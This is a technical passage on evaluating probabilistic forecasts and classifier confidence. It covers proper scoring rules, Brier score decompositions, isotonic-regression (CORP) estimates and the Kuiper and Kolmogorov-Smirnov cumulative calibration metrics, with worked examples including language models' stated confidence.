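A score is a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probability gives the best expected value, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome isn't proper. With a true probability of 0.7, its expected value is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so exaggerating gives a better score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that among powers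 of the absolute difference, from the first power up, only the square is proper.

The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, is also strictly proper. The misclassification rate is proper but not strictly so, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a confidence falls.

Two strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of solar flares, including one from the Korean Space Weather Agency and one from Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecast has the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score is infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin's, because it at least once gave probability zero to an outcome that occurred.

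### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The same algebra works for a group of cases that share a confidence. Let q be the height of the calibration curve at the confidence c, so that a fraction q of these cases have outcome 1. Their average squared difference is (c − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over all the confidences that the classifier uses gives

Brier score = E[(f(X) − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

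where q now stands for the height of the curve at f(X). The first part is the calibration part, or reliability term. The second is called refinement, and it is the score that would remain if someone replaced every confidence with the true frequency at that confidence. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) credits this two-part form to a 1963 paper by Sanders.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. Write ȳ for the overall frequency of outcome 1, which is also the average of q. The variance of q is E[q²] − ȳ², so

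E[q(1 − q)] = ȳ − E[q²] = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − E[(q − ȳ)²]

and therefore

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

with

- reliability = E[(f(X) − q)²]
- resolution = E[(q − ȳ)²]
- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The term "reliability" is confusingly named, since it is zero for a perfectly reliable forecaster and grows as calibration gets worse. It equals the squared ECE of the previous section. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes resolution as the variance of the confidences after perfect recalibration. Many recent papers call the three terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

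The earlier example, with three confidence methods for the same 1,000 answers, gives these values:

| Method | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.0036 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.1936 | 0.19 |

The uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three methods, because the same 600 answers are right in each case. Method A always reports 0.6, the overall frequency, so its reliability and resolution terms are both zero. Method B's confidences are all off by 0.1, so its reliability term is 0.1² = 0.01. Its true frequencies, 0.4 and 0.8, are each 0.2 away from 0.6, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Method C's confidences are all off by 0.06, so its reliability term is 0.06² = 0.0036. Its true frequencies, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, differ from 0.6 by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so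 its resolution, the mean of the squared differences, is 0.05.

Method C has the best Brier score and Method A the worst, but Method A has the best ECE because it has no calibration error, followed by C and then B. Recalibration cannot lower a method's Brier score below the value in the refinement column, so even a perfect correction would only bring Method B down to 0.20, which is still worse than Method C's uncorrected score.

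### Why a low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration

Reliability is a small part of most Brier scores. For Method C it is 0.0036 out of 0.1936, or less than 2%. The derivation shows that reliability is usually small because a confidence that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while differences in how predictable the outcomes are can change the score by much more.

Hoessly (2025) shows this by simulation in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. When the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every prediction equalled the true probability, the median Brier score was 0.167. When the true probabilities came from a medical prediction task with more predictable outcomes, and Hoessly added 0.1 to every prediction, the median was 0.064. The miscalibrated predictions scored much better because their task was easier. A Brier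 score close to ȳ(1 − ȳ) is also ambiguous, because even perfect predictions score about that much if everyone's true risk is close to the average.

The problem is worse when a language model's confidence refers to its own answers, because the outcome is then whether the model was right, and the uncertainty term depends on its accuracy. A second model might get 900 of the 1,000 questions right and report 99% confidence in every answer. It would be wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies. Its reliability term would be 0.0081, its resolution zero and its uncertainty 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.0981, about half of Method C's. Its score is lower because it is more accurate, even though its confidences don't help anyone find its errors.

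Forecasts of external events don't have this problem when all forecasters predict the same events, because they then share the same uncertainty term. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which applies Murphy's decomposition to language models' forecasts for prediction markets, compares models by taking the difference between their squared errors on each market and averaging these differences. This pairing removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The comparison includes only markets where both models gave a usable forecast, because the failures were not random and any made-up replacement forecast would bias the result.

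The three terms show whether a forecaster beats the simplest alternative, which is to always report ȳ. That constant forecast has a Brier score equal to the uncertainty, so a forecaster beats it only if resolution exceeds reliability. Siegert (2018), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives an example of a forecaster who does worse. An event has one of six equally likely probabilities, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.55. The forecaster reports the exact probability in five of the six situations but reports 1 when it is 0.55. That one mistake makes the reliability term 0.034, while the resolution is 0.029. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.215, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would get 0.21.

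Siegert's example also shows the effect of squaring, which gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE. If one classifier has a gap of 0.06 at every confidence, and another is perfectly calibrated on 90% of its cases but has a gap of 0.5 on the rest, their ECEs are 0.06 and 0.05, so the second looks slightly better. Their reliability terms are 0.0036 and 0.025, which makes the second about seven times worse. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends taking the square root of the term to put it back on the scale of the confidences. The square roots are 0.06 and 0.16, so the second classifier is still worse. The choice between squared and absolute gaps therefore depends partly on how much a few large gaps matter.

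### What the resolution term leaves out

Resolution measures how much the true frequencies differ between groups, regardless of whether higher confidence goes with higher frequency. Prati and Johari point out that a classifier with its confidences exactly backwards, 0 whenever the outcome is 1 and 1 whenever it is 0, has the highest possible resolution. On the 1,000 answers it would have a resolution of 0.24, equal to the uncertainty, and a reliability term of 1. This is reasonable because someone who knew about the reversal could turn the confidences into perfect predictions. But resolution measures how useful the confidences could be after recalibration, which may be very different from how useful they are now.

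A resolution of zero is ambiguous too. Either the forecaster failed to tell easy cases from hard ones, or there was no difference to find. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, separate the two possibilities by bringing in Q, the probability of outcome 1 given everything known about a case. Refinement then splits into two parts:

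E[q(1 − q)] = E[(q − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The Brier score of a perfectly calibrated classifier has two parts. The first is the information lost when the classifier reduces all its information about a case to a single confidence. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even with all that information. For example, if half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, a classifier that reports 0.5 for all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 is lost information and 0.09 is irreducible. In Murphy's decomposition, the same classifier has a resolution of zero and an uncertainty of 0.25, just as it would if every case had a true probability of 0.5.

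Recalibration can reduce only the reliability term, because it uses only the confidence and can't recover information the confidence left out. Reducing the information loss requires changing the confidence method. Q is unknown in practice, so the predictions of a strong reference model have to replace it. But comparing confidence methods can give a lower bound on the information loss. Method C's confidences show that the true frequencies of the 1,000 answers have a variance of at least 0.05, so Method A's information loss is at least 0.05 and Method B's is at least 0.01.

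Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, starts from another split of the Brier score, which J. Frank Yates published in 1982. It uses only averages, standard deviations and the covariance between confidence and outcome. With s_f and s_y for the standard deviations of the confidences and outcomes, the rearranged form is

Brier score = (s_f − s_y)² + 2(s_f · s_y − covariance) + (average confidence − ȳ)²

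None of the three terms can be negative. They measure how far the spread of the confidences is from the spread of the outcomes, how far the two are from moving together perfectly, and how far the average confidence is from the overall frequency. For the three methods they are:

| Method | Mismatch in spread | Shortfall in covariance | Difference in averages, squared | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
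| A | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.210 |
| C | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.004 | 0.194 |

Direction matters in this version. For the classifier with reversed confidences, the covariance is as negative as it can be and the shortfall is 0.96, nearly all of its Brier score of 1. The formula also works when every confidence is different, because it doesn't require grouping by confidence. But it doesn't isolate miscalibration. Method B is off by 0.1 at every confidence, but its errors cancel in the average, so the squared difference in averages is zero. Most of its miscalibration is mixed into the other two terms.

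### Estimating the terms from a sample

Murphy's decomposition depends on q, which an analyst has to estimate. If no two confidences in the sample are equal, the observed frequency at each one is a single outcome. The reliability term then equals the Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty for any classifier, so the terms contain no information about calibration.

The traditional solution is to use bins, as with binned ECE. Prati and Johari show that the decomposition is then exact, but for a different set of forecasts, in which the average of its bin replaces each confidence. With two equal-count bins, Methods B and C come out like this:

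| Method | Actual Brier score | Brier score of the binned forecasts | Binned reliability | Binned resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.1936 | 0.2036 | 0.0036 | 0.04 |

Binning reverses the order of the two methods. It improves Method B's score, because the errors within each bin cancel, and worsens Method C's, because binning discards useful differences between confidences. In general, the actual score minus the binned score equals the variance of the confidences minus twice their covariance with the outcomes, both computed within bins. Siegert notes that in 2008 other researchers added two terms to the decomposition to account for this difference.

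Since reliability is the squared ECE, chance raises its binned estimate in the way described earlier. Chance also raises the estimate of resolution by nearly the same amount. The Brier score isn't affected, because the two errors cancel when one subtracts resolution from reliability. Siegert drew 100 samples of 250 forecasts from the forecaster with six probabilities. The estimates of both terms were too high by about 0.003 on average, or roughly a tenth of their true values. Subtracting the expected noise from both terms, as the debiased estimate of squared ECE does, left average errors of −0.001 for reliability and −0.0003 for resolution.

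### Fitting a curve that never falls

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) presents CORP, a method that avoids choosing bins. The paper predates the one on solar flares that shares its title. Like ECEsweep, CORP assumes that the calibration curve never falls. It estimates q by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes. Khan and Misri used isotonic regression to recalibrate Laya, but CORP uses it only to measure calibration.

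The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this curve. It sorts the cases by confidence and starts with each case (or each group of tied cases) as its own block, with the average outcome as its value. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average outcome of all its cases. It stops when the values never fall. Here it is on five cases:

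| Confidence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After two merges | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The outcomes fall from 1 to 0 between confidences 0.6 and 0.8, so the algorithm merges those cases into a block with value 0.5. This is lower than the outcome of 1 at confidence 0.3, so the algorithm adds that case to the block, and the value becomes 2/3. The result has three blocks, which are in effect bins determined by the data.

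CORP then uses three Brier scores: 0.262 for the original confidences, 0.133 for the fitted values and 0.24 for the constant forecast of 0.6. Miscalibration is the improvement from the original confidences to the fitted values, 0.262 − 0.133 = 0.129. Discrimination is the improvement from the constant forecast to the fitted values, 0.24 − 0.133 = 0.107. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score, 0.24. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty equals the original score, 0.129 − 0.107 + 0.24 = 0.262.

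The terms add up exactly to the Brier score, and miscalibration and discrimination are never negative. If the classifier uses few distinct confidences and the observed frequencies never fall as confidence rises, the terms equal Murphy's, so Methods A, B and C keep the values in the table above. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2013) proves that the fitted values are the best non-decreasing ones for every regular proper scoring rule, so the same fit also gives a decomposition of the logarithmic score.

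Dimitriadis and colleagues tested CORP on rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, over 86 days in 2016. For one of the forecasting methods, using 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins produced three very different reliability diagrams, whereas CORP has no such setting to vary. The decomposition for all four methods was:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
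| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts performed worse than a constant forecast would have. But its discrimination was second best, so its poor performance came mostly from miscalibration, which is easier to fix than poor discrimination.

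The drawback of CORP is its assumption that the calibration curve never decreases. Where the true curve falls, the fit flattens it and underestimates both miscalibration and discrimination. For the classifier with reversed confidences, the best non-decreasing curve is flat at 0.6, so CORP gives a miscalibration of 0.76 and a discrimination of zero, where Murphy's terms are 1 and 0.24. CORP's answer may be preferable in this case, since few users would think of reversing the confidences, but a milder dip in the curve would be harder to notice.

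CORP also has a bias in small samples. The fitted curve partly follows the noise in the same outcomes that it then has to predict, so it scores better than the true curve would, and both miscalibration and discrimination come out too high. One case has a simple formula. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated and its confidences are all different but very close to one value, the expected miscalibration term is

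ȳ(1 − ȳ) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

with ȳ here the true frequency. At a frequency of 0.5 that is 0.013 for 100 predictions, more than Method B's real miscalibration of 0.01, and 0.0019 for 1,000. For 86 days and Niamey's rain frequency, it is about 0.014. The miscalibration of the three better rain forecasts, between 0.017 and 0.022, could therefore be mostly noise, but the ensemble's 0.066 is hard to explain that way.

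The bias matters most in comparisons between groups of different sizes, since a model can look poorly calibrated for a group only because the group is small. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) warns about this for clinical models, where analysts often summarize a fitted calibration curve as one number for each group of patients.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) replaces the non-decreasing curve with a straight line, which is much less prone to fitting noise. Under mild conditions the terms still can't be negative, and the simpler fit allows formal tests of whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in discrimination. In tests on forecasts of US inflation, professional forecasters discriminated significantly better than consumers, although the difference in their overall scores was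 usually not significant.

A straight line can miss real miscalibration, however. The best line for Method B moves each confidence a fifth of the way towards 0.6, which improves the Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.208. The miscalibration term is therefore 0.002 instead of 0.01, and the 0.008 that the line misses is subtracted from the discrimination term, which falls from 0.04 to 0.032.

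## The Kuiper metric and cumulative differences

ECE and the reliability term of the Brier score both measure distance from the calibration curve, so they require estimating that curve first, by forming bins or by fitting a line or a step function. The Kuiper metric doesn't require this estimate. It is computed from a running total of outcome minus confidence, with the predictions sorted by confidence.

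### Computing the running total

The calculation has four steps.

1. Sort the predictions from the lowest confidence to the highest.
2. Subtract each confidence from its outcome.
3. Add up the differences one at a time, and divide each running total by the number of predictions.
4. Put a 0 at the start of the resulting list, and subtract its smallest value from its largest.

In symbols, with f_j and y_j for the confidence and outcome of the j-th prediction in sorted order,

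C_k = (1/n) Σ (y_j − f_j), summed over j = 1 to k, with C_0 = 0

Kuiper metric = largest C_k − smallest C_k, over k = 0 to n

The values C_k are the cumulative differences. The five cases that illustrated isotonic regression give the following:

| | Start | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Outcome | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
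| Outcome minus confidence | | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Running total | 0 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cumulative difference | 0 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The largest cumulative difference is 0.20 and the smallest is −0.02, so the Kuiper metric is 0.22. With only five cases, most of that value could be due to chance. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) metric is the largest absolute value in the same list, 0.20.

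Both metrics adapt older tests for comparing probability distributions. Kolmogorov in 1933 and Smirnov in 1939 used the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Around 1960 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas Kuiper added the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other, to test points on a circle, such as times of day. A circle has no natural starting point, and Kuiper's sum is the same wherever the count begins.

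Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov idea to measure the calibration of image classifiers without bins. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, worked out the plots and both metrics. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues then compared them with binned ECE, and renamed the Kuiper metric ECCE-R and the KS metric ECCE-MAD. ECCE stands for "estimated cumulative calibration error", R for range and MAD for maximum absolute deviation.

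### Reading the plot

A plot of C_k against k/n shows where the miscalibration is. Between the j-th and k-th points, the line rises by C_k − C_j over a horizontal distance of (k − j)/n. Dividing one by the other gives

slope = (1/(k − j)) Σ (y_i − f_i), summed over i = j + 1 to k

The slope of the line between two points is the average of outcome minus confidence for the predictions between them. The line rises where the classifier is underconfident, falls where it is overconfident and stays level where it is calibrated. Only the slope matters here, because errors at low confidences shift the rest of the line up or down without changing its slope.

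Tygert drew this plot for a standard image classifier, ResNet18, on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The line was nearly level for the third of the images with the highest confidence (at least 0.97), so the classifier was well calibrated on them. Reliability diagrams made this hard to notice, because with 100 equal-width bins, a third of the data would fall into the last three.

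The running total fluctuates by chance even when calibration is perfect, and short stretches of a random walk often look like trends. Tygert therefore advises trusting only long, steep stretches.

Gupta and colleagues also used the slope to correct confidences. They fitted a smooth curve to the running total of outcomes alone, then replaced each confidence with the curve's slope at that point, which estimates the true frequency. This brings back a choice about smoothing, but only for the correction.

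### The largest total error over any interval

The Kuiper metric has a second definition that is easier to interpret. Take any unbroken run of sorted predictions, from the i-th to the k-th, and add up outcome minus confidence over that run. The terms before the i-th cancel when we subtract one cumulative difference from another, so

(1/n) Σ (y_j − f_j), summed over j = i to k, = C_k − C_(i−1)

Every interval therefore corresponds to a pair of points on the plot, and every pair of points to an interval. The largest absolute difference between any two numbers in a list is the maximum minus the minimum. It follows that

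Kuiper metric = largest absolute total miscalibration over any interval, divided by n

The starting value C_0 = 0 is needed for intervals that begin with the first prediction. In the five cases above, the worst interval contains the cases with confidences 0.3 and 0.6. Their differences add up to 1.1, and 1.1/5 = 0.22, as before.

The sum of the confidences in any range of confidence predicts how many answers in that range are right. The prediction is off by at most n times the Kuiper metric, where n is the total number of answers, and for the worst range it is off by exactly that much. With 1,000 answers and a Kuiper metric of 0.025, the prediction for any range is off by at most 25 answers.

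The Kuiper metric measures a total, so the number of predictions in an interval matters as much as the size of the gap. An interval that contains 1% of the predictions, with an average gap of 0.5, gives a total of only 0.005. The average gap in any interval is therefore at most the Kuiper metric divided by the interval's share of the predictions. This limit is tight for large intervals but becomes nearly useless as they shrink.

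The second definition also gives a lower and an upper bound on the Kuiper metric. The whole data set is one of the intervals, so the metric is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. *Cumulative differences between paired samples* (Kloumann, Korevaar and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point for comparisons of two groups. The absolute value of a sum of errors is at most the sum of their absolute values, so in the population the Kuiper metric never exceeds ECE. Rossellini and colleagues prove this upper bound for the population version, which they call cutoff calibration error.

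### Three metrics and three rankings

In the example of 1,000 answers, every answer in a group has the same confidence, so we only need the cumulative difference at the end of each group. Each group has 250 answers, so it adds a quarter of its gap to the cumulative difference.

| Method | Start | After group 1 | After group 2 | After group 3 | After group 4 | Kuiper metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
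| A | 0 | 0 | | | | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| C | 0 | −0.015 | −0.030 | −0.045 | −0.060 | 0.06 |

Method A has only one group, and its confidence matches its frequency. Method B's line rises and falls by the same amount, so it stays within 0.025 of its starting point. Method C's line falls throughout because every group is overconfident.

| Metric | Method A | Method B | Method C | Order, best first |
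|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | A, C, B |
| Kuiper metric | 0 | 0.025 | 0.06 | A, B, C |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.1936 | C, B, A |

The Brier score ranks the methods in the reverse of the Kuiper order. ECE and the Kuiper metric both rank the uninformative Method A first. They rank B and C differently because ECE adds up the sizes of Method B's errors, while those errors offset each other in the Kuiper metric's running total.

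With two equal-count bins, binned ECE was 0 for Method B, even though the method is miscalibrated. The Kuiper metric can't be 0 here, because each group on its own is also an interval. More generally, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the metric stays above zero for any miscalibrated classifier.

### How the shape of the calibration curve affects the metric

Leaving noise aside, how far the Kuiper metric falls below ECE depends on how the calibration curve crosses the diagonal.

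If the curve stays on one side, the running total moves in only one direction, so its range is the distance from 0 to its final value, which is the average gap. The Kuiper metric, the KS metric, ECE and the difference between average confidence and accuracy are then all equal, as they are for Method C. Gupta and colleagues show that KS and ECE are equal in this case, which they consider usual for a classifier's top predictions. One of their examples is a network that was right on 92.4% of test images and had a KS error of 0.055 from overconfidence. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 0.98, and subtracting its accuracy from its average confidence gives its ECE.

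Suppose the curve crosses the diagonal once, with underconfidence below the crossing and overconfidence above it. Let a be the total gap on the underconfident side and b the total gap on the overconfident side, each weighted by how often the confidences occur. ECE is a + b. The running total rises from 0 to a and then falls to a − b. Its lowest value is 0 if a is at least as large as b, and a − b otherwise, so its range is a in the first case and b in the second. The Kuiper metric is therefore the larger of a and b, which is at least half of ECE.

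With more crossings the gap between the metrics can widen. Suppose the curve has m stretches, each entirely above or entirely below the diagonal. The largest of the m totals is at least ECE/m, and each stretch is an interval, so

ECE/m ≤ Kuiper metric ≤ ECE

| Calibration curve | ECE | Kuiper metric |
|---|---|---|
| On one side of the diagonal, total gap a | a | a |
| One crossing, totals a and b | a + b | the larger of a and b |
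| m alternating stretches, each with total a | m · a | a |

Method B is the worst case for m = 4, since 0.10/4 is 0.025. Stretches of unequal size cancel less. If a classifier is underconfident by a total of 0.04, then overconfident by 0.01, then underconfident by 0.04 again, the running total reaches 0.07 and ECE is 0.09.

The extreme case is the earlier curve that jumps between 0 and 1 without any pattern. Its ECE is about 0.5 and its Kuiper metric is close to 0, but no estimator could have detected that miscalibration. In Method B, by contrast, a gap of 0.1 is easy to detect with 250 answers in each group, yet the Kuiper metric is only a quarter of that gap.

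### When cancellation matters

Whether that shrinkage is a defect depends on how someone uses the confidences. It is harmless for a user who accepts every answer above some cut-off and wants to know how many of the accepted answers are right. With a cut-off of 0.5, the user accepts 750 answers from either method. Method B's confidences in those answers add up to 525, and 500 are right. Method C's add up to 570, and 525 are right. If the user accepts every answer, 600 are right with either method, and the confidences add up to 600 for Method B and 660 for Method C. For this user, the Kuiper metric ranks the two methods correctly and ECE does not.

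Rossellini and colleagues defend letting errors cancel by pointing out that nobody takes an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. People usually act when a probability is high enough, so the errors that hurt them are those that add up across all predictions above or below a cut-off.

They also construct a curve for which cancellation is harmless for a different reason. The confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the true frequency rises in N equal steps, each at the midpoint of the confidences it covers. Every step contains a stretch of underconfidence followed by an equal stretch of overconfidence, each with a total miscalibration of 1/(8N²). The 2N stretches add up to an ECE of 1/(4N), but they cancel in the Kuiper metric, which is 1/(8N²). With ten steps, these are 0.025 and 0.00125. No confidence is off by more than 0.05, and the classifier's only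 fault is that it assigns different confidences to cases with the same true frequency.

Cancellation is a defect for someone who relies on particular confidence values or plans to recalibrate. A user who bets at even odds on each of Method B's 50% answers will lose money, because only 40% of them are right. A perfect correction would lower Method B's Brier score by 0.01 and Method C's by 0.0036, so Method B would improve more even though its Kuiper metric is lower.

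The defect is largest when the best correction would change the order of the confidences. Suppose a model's answers form 20 equal groups with confidences of 0.41, 0.42 and so on to 0.60, and the fraction of correct answers is alternately 0.2 above and 0.2 below the confidence. The Kuiper metric is only 0.01, but ECE is 0.20. Someone who knew the pattern could split the answers into one half that is right about 70% of the time and another that is right about 30% of the time. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) compares cutoff calibration error with the loss that a user could avoid by making the best correction to the confidences. The two rise and fall together when that correction never reverses the order of the confidences, but not otherwise.

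When language models write their confidence as a number, many answers share the same number, which limits how much overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the Kuiper metric. The answers that share a number form an interval, so the metric is at least their share of the questions times the gap between their confidence and accuracy. In Dai and Wang's study, GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions, so a gap of 0.1 on those questions would make the Kuiper metric at least 0.042.

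Tygert reports real examples of the same weakness in a related use of the metric, comparing the images of one ImageNet class with all images of similar confidence rather than comparing outcomes with confidences. For sunglasses and for wild boar, the plot dropped steeply at the highest confidences, but the drop hardly affected either metric. A drop that stays within the range the line has already covered can't change the maximum or the minimum. Kloumann and colleagues similarly found that oscillations reduced both metrics in one of their simulations. Tygert advises people with many data sets to compute the metric for all of them and look at the plots of those with high values, but this may miss data sets whose errors alternate.

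### The Kuiper metric and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov metric

The KS metric is the running total's greatest distance from 0, and the Kuiper metric is the distance between its highest and lowest points. Because the running total starts at 0, its highest point is never below 0 and its lowest is never above 0. The Kuiper metric is therefore the sum of these two points' distances from 0, while the KS metric is the larger of the two distances. So the Kuiper metric is between one and two times the KS metric.

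Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues computed both for ResNet18 on individual ImageNet classes, each with 1,300 images:

| Class | KS metric | Kuiper metric |
|---|---|---|
| Night snake | 0.0806 | 0.0827 |
| Sidewinder (a rattlesnake) | 0.0708 | 0.1075 |
| Eskimo dog or husky | 0.0553 | 0.0672 |
| Wild boar | 0.1161 | 0.1172 |
| Sunglasses | 0.0997 | 0.0998 |

For the night snake, the wild boar and the sunglasses, the running total stayed almost entirely on one side of 0, so the Kuiper and KS metrics nearly agree. For the sidewinder, it reached 0.0708 from 0 on one side and 0.0367 on the other. Over the worst interval, the confidences misstate the number of correct predictions by about 140, while the KS metric corresponds to an error of only 92. ResNet18 also looks better calibrated for the sidewinder than for the night snake by the KS metric, but worse by the Kuiper metric.

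KS also depends on the direction of sorting. For example, a classifier with one crossing might have a total underconfidence of 0.02 at low confidences and a total overconfidence of 0.05 at high ones. In ascending order of confidence, the running total goes from 0 to 0.02 and then to −0.03, so KS is 0.03. In descending order, it goes from 0 to −0.05 and then to −0.03, so KS is 0.05. The Kuiper metric is 0.05 in both cases. Tygert proves more generally that starting the sum at a different prediction shifts every cumulative difference by the same constant, which leaves the range unchanged. The Kuiper metric therefore weights an error of a given size equally wherever it occurs on the confidence scale, as Kuiper's test did for points on a circle.

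### Tied confidences and the starting value

Sorting by confidence doesn't determine the order of predictions with equal confidence, and a bad order can make the Kuiper metric misleading. For example, all 1,000 of Method A's answers have confidence 0.6. If the data file lists the 600 right answers first, the running total rises by 0.4/1,000 for each of them and reaches 0.24 before it returns to 0. The Kuiper metric would then be 0.24, even though Method A is perfectly calibrated.

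Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues break ties by adding tiny random amounts to the confidences. This removes the systematic error but leaves some noise. For Method A, the result changes from run to run and averages about 0.02 over random orders.

Tygert (2022), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, proposes an alternative without randomness, which Kloumann and colleagues also use. It replaces each group of ties with a single observation that has the group's average outcome and combined weight. The running total then has one point for each distinct confidence, at the end of its group, where the order within the group no longer matters. These points also lie on the randomly ordered version, so the new value is never higher than the one from random ordering. For Method A it is 0. The values above for all three methods use this alternative, which suits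 language models that state their confidence in round numbers.

The starting value is essential when ties are merged. The second model from the discussion of the Brier score reports 0.99 for every answer and gets 900 of 1,000 right. Its list has only two values, 0 and −0.09, so the Kuiper metric is 0.09. Without the starting 0, the list would have one value and the metric would be 0, whatever the model's accuracy.

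Published software doesn't always follow the definition. The documentation of MAPIE, a Python library for measuring the uncertainty of predictions, describes its Kuiper function as computing ECCE-R. Its example has five predictions, with these values in sorted order:

| Confidence | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative difference | −0.02 | −0.062 | −0.162 | −0.142 | −0.122 |

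With the starting 0, the range is 0.162. The documented output is 0.857, which matches 0.142, the range without the starting 0, divided by the noise scale of 0.166. The noise scale is the standard deviation that the last cumulative difference would have under perfect calibration. Leaving out the 0 changes the range by at most 1/n when every prediction has its own point. Dividing by the noise scale matters much more, because the result is no longer an error size between 0 and 1. For example, the sidewinder's 0.1075 becomes 8.267.

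The cumulative metrics have no bins to choose, but a reader comparing two published values still has to know how each author handled ties and whether they divided by the noise scale. This qualifies the argument by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues that the metrics have no settings to tune, so that "fudging their results is simply impossible".

### Weights and subgroups

Sometimes the predictions in a test set should not all count equally, for example because the test set contains too few of the cases that are common in real use. Tygert's weighted version gives the j-th prediction a positive weight w_j and divides by the total weight instead of by n:

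C_k = Σ w_j (y_j − f_j), summed over j = 1 to k, divided by the sum of all n weights

The horizontal axis of the plot becomes the share of the total weight up to each prediction. A prediction with more weight moves the line further both vertically and horizontally, so the slope is still the average miscalibration, now weighted. The proof about intervals still works with weighted totals.

Weights can change the Kuiper metric without changing ECE. Suppose each answer in Method B's most confident group counts five times as much as each answer in the other groups. The four groups then have 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8 of the total weight. The cumulative differences are 0.0125, 0, 0.0125 and −0.05, and the Kuiper metric rises from 0.025 to 0.0625 because the opposite errors no longer balance. ECE remains 0.10 because every gap is still 0.1.

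A single heavily weighted observation can also dominate. Tygert found one in census data on 583 households in Humboldt County, California. It distorted a bin in every reliability diagram. In the cumulative plot it appeared as a long, steep segment that was easy to recognize and didn't affect the slopes elsewhere. The Kuiper metric still includes such jumps, which can be as large as 0.1 for an observation with 10% of the total weight.

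Neither weighting nor sorting helps when opposite errors occur at the same confidence in different groups of cases, as they did for Laya's questions with few and with many options. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) address this by computing the Kuiper metric separately for each of many subgroups. They divide each value by the subgroup's noise scale, multiply it by the noise scale of the whole data set and report the largest result. Small subgroups have large noise scales, so they need a larger error to determine the reported value. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues found that the estimates were mainly noise without this adjustment.

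## Sampling noise, significance and sample size

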